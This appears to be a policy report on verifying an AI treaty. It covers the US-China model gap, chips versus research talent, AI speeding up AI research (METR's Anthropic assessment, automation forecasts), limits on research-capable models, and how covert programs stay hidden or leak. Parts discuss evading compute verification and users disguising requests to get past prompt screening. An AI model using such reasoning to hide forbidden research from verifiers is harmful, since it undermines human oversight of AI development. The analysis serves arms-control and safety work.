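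The same model looks weaker on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. It scored 40, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (2026), while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November. V4.1 Flash does beat DeepSeek's own V4 Pro, with a third as many parameters and at about a quarter of the price. Franzen's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (2026) found that early outside tests gave clearer support for its value for money than for any lead in ability.

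The latest figures are for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that the model matched an earlier closed American model on one index within 93 days, but was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the Intelligence Index.

Longer records show no clear trend. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed US models by an average of seven months since 2023. In May 2025, Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* put the lag at three to six months and predicted that it would shorten. If the minutes are right, Liang's estimate is longer than any recent outside estimate.

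| Source | Date | Lag behind American models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Recorded Future | May 2025 | 3–6 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | about 8 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| Liang, in minutes seen by Zhang | July 2026 | 12–18 months (DeepSeek) |
| Dan Wang, Hoover Institution | November 2026 | 6–9 months |
| EconoTimes | December 2026 | 93 days on one index (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |

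In late 2026, the best Chinese models are probably six to nine months behind the leading models, and further behind on hacking and on tests that developers can't prepare for.

### What the labs' leaders blame

Liang told investors that the difference in resources explained all the other differences, including those in talent. He said the largest American models use about 800 billion parameters for each token, while the most advanced Chinese models use tens of billions. DeepSeek could not afford to train a model as large as the largest American ones even if it spent all of its roughly $7 billion in new funding on computing. Salaries are a fairly small part of its costs.

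Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a Beijing conference in January 2026 that American labs could devote huge amounts of computing to research, while Alibaba used most of its own to serve customers. Lin put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) described similar caution among other Chinese technology leaders that month.

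Executives at rival companies all give a shortage of chips as their explanation, and the companies' spending on chips rented abroad supports it. Their statements alone would be weaker evidence, because executives have other reasons to blame chips. A founder raising money for hardware won't dwell on the team's weaknesses, and complaining about export controls may help to get them lifted.

### Meta's chips and Meta's models

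Mark Zuckerberg said in January 2024 that Meta would have the computing power of about 600,000 H100s by the end of the year. That is thirty times what DeepSeek has in mid-2026 according to the minutes, although Meta also needs chips for its advertising and social media feeds. In April 2025 Meta released two Llama 4 models that disappointed most users. A specially tuned version of one of them, Maverick, reached second place on a popular chatbot leaderboard, but the version people could download ranked 32nd.

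Maverick's training took 2.4 million H100-hours, slightly fewer than the H800-hours DeepSeek used to train V3. Meta meant to use its extra chips on Behemoth, a much larger model that also served as Maverick's teacher, but never released it. In *Meta Superintelligence* (2025), SemiAnalysis blamed Behemoth's problems on an attention method that handled long texts badly, a change partway through training in how the model assigned tokens to experts, and poorly cleaned web data. If this outside account is right, Meta's problem was its judgment about design and data. The company had trained Llama 3 smoothly on 16,384 chips a year earlier, so it clearly knew how to operate a cluster.

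Meta then set out to buy experience. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, put Scale's head, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory, and reportedly offered some researchers more than $100 million each. The laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Meta said its rebuilt training methods could match Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. If methods across the field improve threefold each year, a year of general progress would account for only part of that gain, and the new staff and rebuilding may have contributed a further factor of three or more. That is a large effect, but the estimate relies on Meta's own comparison of small models.

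In October 2026 Meta introduced Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, and claimed state-of-the-art results on agent tasks. In November Artificial Analysis scored Muse Wonder at 44, a little above V4.1 Flash and well below Claude Fable 5.2, but did not score the Full version. So eighteen months after Llama 4, Meta was competitive again but had not clearly passed the best Chinese labs, despite having far more chips and money.

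### xAI and the national projects

Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023 with eleven other founders, who came from companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. In 2024 xAI built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in 122 days. It reached the frontier in February 2025, 19 months after the announcement, when it released Grok 3, which briefly led the same chatbot leaderboard.

xAI did this with a great deal of computing. Outside estimates for Grok 3 exceed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about a hundred times as much as DeepSeek-V3, the base of the R1 model that DeepSeek had released a month earlier. Grok 3 was better than R1 on some tests, but not by a margin that reflected this difference. Chips can apparently make up for less efficient methods, provided the team is good enough to complete the run. SpaceX, which has since absorbed xAI, now owns the largest AI data center in the world, yet Anthropic had the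 top score on LiveBench.

National projects have had less success. Abu Dhabi's government-funded Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon-180B in 2023 with about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3 a year later. On a standard test of general knowledge, Falcon answered about 70% of the questions correctly and V3's base model 87%. The institute's next two families of models were far smaller, with at most 11 billion parameters. In 2025, Swiss universities trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Apertus, on up to 4,096 chips of a national supercomputer. Apertus used about twice V3's compute and performed roughly as well as Meta's Llama 3 from the year before.

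The Apertus team wanted a fully open model for many languages, not a leading one, and left out data whose owners had objected to its use. Both projects still matter for verification because each training run exceeded the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. So a state without a leading lab can break a treaty's limit on training compute long before it can build a frontier model.

### Separating chips from skill

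Chips alone did not determine which AI developers led in 2025. Meta had many chips but did not lead, while DeepSeek got near the lead with far fewer. Research talent alone doesn't explain who leads either, at least going by publications. China is still behind, although Recorded Future ranks Tsinghua University and Peking University first and second among all institutions by number of papers at NeurIPS from 2021 to 2024.

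A rough calculation suggests that the chip shortage is large enough to explain the Chinese lag without any shortage of skill. If the leaders' training compute grows fourfold a year, close to the rate Epoch AI measured up to 2024, and their methods improve threefold, the product of the two grows twelvefold. A follower with equally good methods but fewer chips would then lag by:

*lag in years = log(shortage of chips) ÷ log(12)*

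Parrack's figure of a 3.5-fold chip shortage for a single lab implies a lag of six months. The ninefold national shortage implies a lag of 11 months, and Liang's figure of a twentyfold shortage implies 14 or 15. The measured lag of six to nine months is at the low end of this range.

This doesn't prove that Chinese researchers are as good as American ones. The labs also distill American models and read American papers, which shortens their lag and could hide a weakness in their own research. Dan Wang points out that many Chinese researchers move to the United States partly because they get much more compute there, so part of America's apparent advantage in talent is due to chips.

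The successful labs are also survivors of a much larger field. Recorded Future counts 302 generative AI services registered in China by January 2025. Of the best-known startups it names, 01.AI stopped training very large models in early 2025 and Baichuan has since turned to medicine. Both worked under the same export controls and hired from the same universities as DeepSeek and Moonshot. Even a country with many capable engineers can't be sure that any particular team will succeed, although its government can wait and take over one that has.

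### What a secret program would lack

A covert program would lose access to rented chips in foreign data centers, because those centers would be declared under a treaty and their owners could not knowingly rent them out for a forbidden run. According to the Asia Society, Chinese labs use such chips for most of their frontier training. The program would have to rely on smuggled chips or on domestic ones, which bring the losses described earlier.

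A secret program would also be a single lab, whereas the Chinese companies learn from each other. For example, Zhipu's GLM-5 model uses an attention method that DeepSeek published, and DeepSeek had already paid for the tests that showed it worked. A secret program could copy such methods, but it would not share its own or get comments on them. Losing revenue would matter less, because a state can pay for 10,000 chips out of its budget.

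A covert program has an advantage over a company because it has no customers and could use all its chips for research and training. Lin complained that customers used up most of Alibaba's compute. A covert program with 20,000 H100-equivalents could therefore do more research than a company with the same number of chips that serves millions of users a day.

The number of months by which Chinese developers lag can't be applied directly to a covert program. DeepSeek and Moonshot are trying to catch up with leaders that keep advancing, and both keep acquiring chips. A covert program would have a nearly fixed stock of chips, but it would be trying to catch up with declared labs that had slowed down or stopped.

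Parrack's figures imply that an American lab's 3.5-fold advantage in compute would make its research about 1.9 times as fast, so speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. By that rule, a thirtyfold shortage would slow a program by a factor of about six, compared with the factor of 14 implied by the AI Futures Project's estimate. The AI Futures Project was modeling a different situation, an intelligence explosion, and nobody has observed a thirtyfold shortage in an otherwise equal lab. A verifier should still take seriously the possibility that the shortage would slow a program only sixfold.

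Military tenders support the earlier point that a covert program in China would need engineers from Chinese companies. McFaul and Bresnick found that the Chinese military buys commercial models, and that in May 2025 one of its laboratories asked for just sixteen H100s for research using DeepSeek and Alibaba models. A secret project would not appear in public tenders, though.

The next year may show how much the Chinese labs' results depended on foreign inputs. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*, describes how Washington and the American labs moved in November 2026 to block smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation all at once. If Chinese models fall well behind in 2027, the labs' earlier results will be weaker evidence of what an isolated program could do. If the lag barely changes, there will be a much stronger case for assuming that a covert program could keep going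 on its own.

Based on these cases, it is reasonable for now to assume that an established Chinese or American team working in secret with 10,000 to 20,000 H100-equivalents could build a model of about Kimi K3's level within one to two years. The team would be limited more by its lack of chips than by any lack of skill. A state that has only chips would probably need longer than the 19 months xAI took to get as close to the frontier, because xAI recruited experienced founders openly and had ten times as many chips as such a state could easily hide.

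## AI systems in place of scarce researchers

If AI systems can replace the experienced people that a state without a leading lab lacks, inspectors can no longer rely on that shortage to limit what the state could do with hidden chips. AI already does much of the daily work in the leading labs, although people there still decide what is worth trying.

### What AI does in a research lab

Programming shows the largest gains. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in code output for the second quarter of 2026, but its research did not speed up eightfold. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, points out that if research needed code and other work in a fixed ratio, the time spent on other work would limit the gain in code output from faster coding. If staff had spent half their time coding, for example, even instant coding could only double code output. The eightfold rise therefore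 suggests that staff now write much more code for each idea, perhaps to test ideas they would once have dropped. The extra tests are worth less on average than the earlier ones.

AI systems are also good at writing kernels. On Anthropic's hardest open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, according to gentic.news. METR measures progress by the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or grown about sevenfold a year. A model that succeeds half the time still needs a person or another model to check its work.

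The evidence on debugging is thinner. Models find ordinary programming errors easily, but public measurements don't show how well they diagnose a stalled run on thousands of chips. Such faults are hard to reproduce, so developers can't easily turn them into practice tasks for models.

People have kept their lead over AI longest in research taste, the judgment of which problems matter and when an approach has failed. Anthropic described this as the main remaining human advantage. In September 2026 it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Tadepalli describes a catalogue that sorts Anthropic's model research into 378 kinds of task, weights each by the staff time it takes and rates how far AI has taken it over. Anthropic has published only the totals, so outsiders can't tell whether the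 remaining tasks are the ones a covert program would find hardest to staff.

### How much faster the research goes

Researchers' estimates of how much AI speeds up their own work are unreliable. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median respondent reported about four times their usual output with the company's Mythos Preview model. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report that relied on a staff survey, and objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's own research had also shown that people are poor judges of how AI affects their productivity.

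The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

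Other ways of analyzing the same scores give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it.

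Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis would be important for judging a covert program because it might show how much the speed-up depends on having plenty of chips.

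Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious. The public version of its August report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below twofold and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

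A roughly twofold speedup at Anthropic is believable, though the uncertainty interval is wide. A covert program might not get the same benefit, because Anthropic's models were helping experts who could recognize bad suggestions and had a great many chips for testing good ones. Nobody has published a comparable measurement for a new team with 10,000 chips.

### Forecasts of full automation

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is roughly what METR's figures of 1.9 and 80% imply. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They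 also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines than before. Even the most aggressive version of its model gave a chance below 4% of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. The November update uses several methods.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
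|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in Anthropic's automation levels | late 2027 |
| Extending the growing speed-up per point of benchmark progress | July or December 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of their speed-up | mid-2028 |
| The group's full model, fitted to the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

These dates agree more closely than independent estimates would, because several of the methods use data from the same company over the same few months. Lifland and colleagues say METR's assessment influenced them more than any other evidence. They also couldn't work out why their model had missed the acceleration, which is a reason to distrust the model's new date of February 2027 in particular.

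Others expect this to take much longer. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. The trend at Anthropic could also flatten, since one year of fast progress on well-defined tasks is weak evidence of how soon AI will acquire the judgment that people still supply. But a verifier can't safely assume that skilled people will still be scarce after 2027.

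### Which assistants a covert program would have

Open-weight models are the easiest assistants to get, and nobody outside the hidden site can see what they are used for. Most of the best ones are Chinese, and the best Chinese models are about six to nine months behind the leading models. At METR's doubling rate, that lag would make their time horizon a quarter to two-fifths as long as that of the leading models.

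Tadepalli's model can help estimate how much more work this lag would leave for people. It assumes AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. Under its central estimate of how research work divides between short and long tasks, AI takes on 60% of the work that people still do each time the horizon doubles. A lag of six to nine months would therefore leave people with 3.6 to 6.7 times as much work as the best models would. At the low end of Tadepalli's range, it would leave them with about twice as much.

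Stealing a model's weights would remove the lag. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and might get the weights too. A state that stole the weights would have to run a very large model on its own chips, and would have to steal again to get later versions.

A state with a leading lab could keep using that lab's earlier models, since an agreement that limited new training would leave the existing model files in place. The United States would have the best of these models. The engineers who trained them would know their weaknesses.

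The program could use the strongest models through commercial services without stealing them, but the provider would see every request. Scher proposes using software to screen all prompts, tool use and outputs on declared chips for forbidden research. AI companies already screen for other misuse. But users can sometimes disguise a request, and enforcing a ban on research assistance would require distinguishing forbidden work from ordinary programming.

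### Labor and computing power in one formula

Extra researchers, human or artificial, are useful only if the program can test what they propose. Economists describe such a relationship with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function, which combines two inputs into one output. With equal weights on research compute and research labor, it is:

*research effort = (½ × compute^r + ½ × labor^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ*

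The elasticity σ measures how easily labor and compute can replace each other. If it is above 1, enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute. If it is below 1, a fixed amount of compute caps output, however much labor is added. At zero, the two work only in a fixed ratio, like drivers and trucks.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. A company that can easily substitute compute for labor should respond by buying much more compute per employee, and the labs did. Their estimate of σ, from 27 yearly observations, was 2.58, which makes labor and compute strong substitutes.

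Another version of the estimate replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest models. Because those models grew quickly, each experiment became more expensive even as computing became cheaper. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that more labor achieves nothing without more large experiments.

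The data aren't good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every lab always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption weakens the second estimate most, because it implies that the number of large experiments a lab could run never changed. Their headcounts also include people who do no research, and they pieced together many wages from job advertisements and salary websites.

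Tom Davidson had argued against a low σ a few months earlier, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so developers can now run fewer near-frontier experiments than they could ten years ago. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Davidson sees no sign that it did. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given quality, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them.

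Davidson adds that estimates from other industries measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI systems doing research could also become smarter and faster. The median guess among eight human AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best one. Davidson's most likely range for σ is 0.83 to 1, which allows a large acceleration before the shortage of compute limits progress. He calls these conclusions rough and gives only a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year.

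Researchers who run such experiments mostly take a middle position. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, those interviewed expected experiments to be a bottleneck but thought abundant AI labor might still make progress 2 to 20 times as fast. AI could design better experiments, run smaller ones and choose more carefully which to run. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) instead models algorithmic progress as depending on experimental compute alone, partly because this simplifies the calculation.

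### Ten times the researchers on the same chips

Suppose a covert program has a balanced mix of researchers and chips, and AI systems then multiply its research labor by ten. The table shows how much its research effort would grow under different values of σ. The middle column assumes that the AI systems need no chips, and the next column assumes that they take a fifth of the chips away from experiments.

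| σ | Basis | Effort with ten times the labor | Same, with a fifth of the chips running assistants | Ceiling with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, raw compute | 4.6× | 4.4× | none |
| 1 | top of Davidson's range | 3.2× | 2.8× | none |
| 0.83 | bottom of Davidson's range | 2.8× | 2.4× | 32× |
| 0.7 | labor and capital in US manufacturing | 2.4× | 2.0× | 5× |
| 0 | Whitfill and Wu, near-frontier experiments | 1× | 0.8× | 1× |

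The program does more than four times as much research on the same chips if substitutability is high, but if there is none, it gains nothing and loses a fifth of its experiments. Substitutability values between 0.7 and 1 seem most plausible, because labs can clearly save some compute by thinking harder but can't avoid large tests altogether. At those values, research effort would double or triple.

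The starting balance between researchers and chips matters as much as σ. A state with 10,000 chips and a handful of competent researchers would leave chips idle or run badly chosen experiments. AI labor would therefore help it even at a σ of zero, until it had enough labor to use its chips well. This means automation most helps the cheater with the greatest shortage of researchers. An American or Chinese team that already has enough researchers would gain less, and its gain would depend heavily on σ.

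The number of chips the assistants need depends on the model. At 10% of its peak speed, an H100 generates about 1,300 tokens a second from a model of DeepSeek-V3's size. At 50 tokens a second each, 1,000 assistants would need about 40 chips. With a model that uses 800 billion parameters for each token, Liang's figure for the largest American ones, they would need about 800 chips. Reading long files takes more chips in both cases. Mowshowitz quotes Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that AI companies use their models with 10,000 times as much compute as the public does. If Anthropic's speed-up depends on use that heavy, a program with 10,000 chips would get only part of it.

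The number of assistants would also grow without more chips. Tadepalli estimates that AI's efficiency on a given task improves about 2.5-fold a year, so the same chips could do the work of 2.5 times as many AI researchers each year if the program obtained the improvements. A covert program would have a roughly fixed supply of chips and human staff. In the model, AI research that makes AI more efficient could sustain an acceleration under those conditions only if AI took over the remaining human tasks fast enough and its efficiency at least doubled each time cumulative research doubled.

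Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency is 1.07 doublings, barely above the threshold, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Erdil and colleagues' earlier estimate from computer chess, 0.83, is below it. In simulations that varied all the inputs, the acceleration sustained itself in 49% of cases, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. In the model, the number of chips affects how fast the process starts but not whether it eventually sustains itself, so a small hidden cluster would be slower but could still do harm. However, the model leaves out the compute that experiments need, so it probably overstates the prospects of a program with few chips.

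### Fewer people to find

Automation would remove some jobs in a secret program much sooner than others. Of the 43 people behind South Korea's A.X K2, 38 worked on model or data engineering, where AI is already useful. If AI did nine-tenths of the work of those 38, the team would shrink to about nine, so the program would have fewer people to recruit and fewer who could reveal it.

The remaining staff would be harder to replace. The program would still need someone to approve the final design, experts to judge the AI assistants' work and technicians to repair the hardware. A verifier who tracked only people who had worked on large training runs would miss fewer of the important staff than one who tried to track every programmer. This advantage would fade as AI acquired research taste. A state that relied on its own new graduates might also never employ anyone on the verifier's list.

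Automation would make whistleblowers less useful to verifiers, but it would not hide the chips, power supply or cooling. As a program replaced people with AI, verification would depend more on finding its data center, and verifiers would have reason to look for somewhat smaller sites.

### Keeping research-capable models from being built or spread

Governments could try to keep a covert program from getting capable assistants. Scher suggests that an agreement could combine the 5% limit on code in training data with a maximum score on tests of AI research ability. Because a simple test might understate a model's skills, inspectors would have to fine-tune the model and try other ways of drawing out hidden ones. Even then, nobody can currently prove that a model lacks an ability. The limit on code would also weaken the programming assistants that many companies now sell, so developers would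 resist it.

For models that already exist, Scher suggests better security at AI companies, export rules and restrictions on publishing weights. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, set a loose precedent when it added "intrusion software" to its list in 2013. Such controls slow legal transfers but don't prevent theft.

Declared chips could be restricted to approved models. An approved list is safer than a list of banned models, because inspectors can't be sure that an unlisted model is incapable of forbidden research. To get a model approved, developers could filter its training data, make it unlearn certain skills or train it to refuse research requests. None of these methods is robust yet. Inspectors would also need proof of which model the chips were running, without exposing the owner's secrets. Scher compares this with the digital locks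 that publishers put on films and software, which have a poor record.

Running a model takes relatively few chips, so these restrictions work well only if they cover nearly all chips. They have no effect on hidden compute. Their main value against a covert program is in stopping it from using declared data centers for research that its own chips don't have the capacity for.

### The date a treaty begins

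Restrictions on research-capable models work best before such models exist. METR's findings suggest that Anthropic's models may already be partly capable of research. If open-weight models stay six to nine months behind, then between April and July 2027 anyone could download a rough equivalent of what Anthropic was using in October 2026. It could take somewhat longer, since Anthropic also uses models it hasn't released. An agreement that stopped the release of weights before such a model came out would keep this level of help from states without a lab, unless they stole the weights, but a later agreement could not recall copies that had already been downloaded.

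The AI Futures Project intended Plan A to begin a year before AI can take over the work of programmers. Under the group's November forecasts, the plan would have to take effect almost immediately to meet that goal. If Erdil's median forecast of 2040 is closer to the truth, a treaty that began in 2028 could still rely on the scarcity of researchers for about a decade.

Starting a treaty early would restrain the United States and China less than other states, because their labs would keep the models they already have. The start date would mainly determine how good those models are. Scher notes that domestic regulation could delay the development of research-capable models while governments are still negotiating, so national rules on training and on releasing weights are useful before any treaty exists.

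## What secrecy costs a research team and how such teams are exposed

A secret research team loses time before its recruits begin work. An ordinary American government background check can take months or years, according to AI Frontiers. A recruit who waits six months for clearance misses a quarter of a two-year program. Security controls can also slow the work once recruits have started. Since Edward Snowden leaked its files in 2013, the National Security Agency (NSA) has required two authorized people to approve high-risk tasks. An AI team with such a rule would react more slowly whenever a training run failed.

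The leaders of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took security risks to put people to work sooner. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* says they were always short of trained staff and weighed each person's usefulness against the danger of hiring them. Oppenheimer took charge of Los Alamos with only an interim clearance. In July 1943 General Leslie Groves ordered a full one, although an investigator suspected that Oppenheimer still had Communist ties. The leaders of a covert AI program with few experts to choose from would face similar decisions.

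Managers of secret work also divide it into compartments, so that people know only what their own job requires. The physicist Richard Feynman described an example in a 1975 lecture, *Los Alamos from Below*. Young technicians in a computing group had been punching numbers into machines without knowing why, and had solved three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them the purpose, they invented better procedures and solved nine problems in three months. This is one man's anecdote, and some of the gain came from working on several problems at once, but it shows how much a team can lose when its members don't know enough to improve their work.

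Oppenheimer avoided part of this problem. He insisted on free discussion inside Los Alamos and in return accepted tight controls on contact with the outside, according to OSTI's *Scientists and Security*. An AI team would have good reason to do the same. For example, an engineer who isn't allowed to see the training data can't check whether a bad batch caused a loss spike. But open discussion also means that each member knows more that they could reveal.

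A secret team gets no outside criticism. Sakana AI published its kernels and learned from outsiders who tried them that its tests were flawed. A covert team could rely on similarly flawed tests for months. It would also have to turn away good candidates it didn't trust, which would shrink an already small pool of recruits.

Nobody has measured how much all this would slow an AI team. The Manhattan Project went from plans on paper to a tested bomb in less than three years, so secrecy doesn't have to cripple a program with enough money and talent. As a guess, an established lab that went secret as a group and let its staff keep talking freely to each other would lose 10–30% of its speed, while a newly recruited, strictly compartmentalized team might lose half.

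### Three secret programs

The Manhattan Project had 125,310 workers at its peak. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, estimated that turnover had brought the total who had worked on it to about 485,000 by August 1945. Only officials and top scientists knew the project's purpose, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Spotlight*.

Even so, many secrets got out. Agents handled more than 1,500 leaks of classified information and about 100 cases of suspected espionage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*. Most of the leaks were careless talk. One press report described Los Alamos as a secret city and named Oppenheimer as its director, according to the Nuclear Museum. Germany and Japan don't seem to have learned how far the work had progressed, but the Soviet Union did, through spies inside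 the project. The Army's security staff had largely failed to see that an ally was trying to steal the bomb's secrets, according to the New York Times' *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* (2014).

Biopreparat is a closer parallel to a covert AI program because it broke a treaty. The Soviet government created this network of institutes and factories in 1973, a year after signing the convention that banned biological weapons, and disguised it as civilian drug research. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, said it employed about 30,000 people. Western governments became suspicious in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Firm evidence came only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain. The convention provided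 for no inspections, which made the secret easier to keep.

Iran hid nuclear sites from inspectors who were already visiting the country. Its nuclear program employs thousands of scientists and engineers at dozens of sites (Fortune, 2025), but those figures include declared work. The number of people who knew about the hidden sites is not public. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed a secret heavy-water plant at Arak, and satellite images confirmed it that December, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Iran's Main Nuclear Facilities*.

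Western intelligence services discovered the underground enrichment plant at Fordow before Iran admitted to it in 2009. Asia Times says construction began in about 2006, but KVIA, an American television station, reports that satellite images show work there in 2004 and that inspectors have images from 2002. Photographs of the site therefore existed for years before anyone publicly explained them.

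Another site stayed hidden for much longer. Albright, Heinonen and colleagues describe an underground facility that belonged to Amad, Iran's nuclear weapons project of the early 2000s. Inspectors didn't know of its link to Amad until Israel seized part of Iran's nuclear archive in 2018, and Israeli officials said they hadn't known either.

| Program | People | Time hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
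| Manhattan Project | 125,310 at peak, about 485,000 in all | about 3 years from the public | Spies told the Soviet Union; the US announced it in 1945 |
| Biopreparat | about 30,000 | about 16 years | A senior defector |
| Iran: Fordow | not public | 3–7 years | Western intelligence |
| Iran: Amad site | not public | about 15 years | A stolen archive |

### The chance that an insider reveals the program

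The earlier examples of leak risk rest on a simple formula. With *N* insiders, an independent yearly chance *p* that each reveals the program, and *t* years:

*chance of exposure = 1 − exp(−N × p × t)*

The expected number of disclosures is *N* × *p* × *t*. For 1,000 people over five years, a *p* of 4 in a million gives 0.02 expected disclosures and a 2% chance of exposure, while a *p* of 1 in 10,000 gives 0.5 and a 39% chance.

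| Insiders | *p* = 4 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 2.45 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 2% | 6% | 22% |
| 150 | 0.3% | 7% | 17% | 53% |
| 500 | 1% | 22% | 46% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 39% | 71% | 99% |

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, derived the first and third of these rates from American scandals. Grimes assumed that each secret had reached a 50% chance of exposure by the time an insider revealed it, and calculated *p* from that. The NSA's PRISM surveillance program, which involved 30,000 people and was exposed after six years, gives 4.09 in a million. The Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated for decades, gives almost the same rate. The FBI's misuse of forensic evidence, which involved 500 people and was also exposed after six years, gives 2.45 in 10,000, which is 60 times higher. The earlier examples used a rate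 of one in a thousand, four times higher still, so they probably exaggerated a covert program's risk of exposure.

The lowest rate is probably too low, because Grimes deliberately overcounted insiders. The 30,000 people were the NSA's whole staff, most of whom knew nothing about PRISM. If 1,000 knew, the same calculation gives about 1.2 in 10,000. However, all three secrets came out, and the sample can't include secrets that never do, which biases the rates upward.

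Biopreparat suggests a much lower rate in a repressive state. Applying the same method to Pasechnik's defection, with 30,000 staff over 16 years, gives a rate of 1.4 in a million per person per year. If only a tenth of the staff understood the real purpose, the rate is 14 in a million, still far below the FBI's.

Critics have raised two objections to the paper. nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed out that for shrinking groups Grimes's formula lets the probability that a secret has already been exposed fall over time, which is impossible. The error doesn't affect groups of constant size, and Grimes used a corrected formula in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. In the same discussion, Martin Robbins made the more damaging objection that nobody can derive a general value of *p* from three such different cases.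 The model is therefore better for comparing programs than for predicting whether a particular one will stay secret.

### Who counts as an insider, and what would make them talk

People who leave a program still know about it. If a team of 150 replaced 15% of its members each year, about 110 former members would know the secret after five years. If each person who knew had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing the program each year, including former members would raise the chance of exposure over those five years from 7% to 10%.

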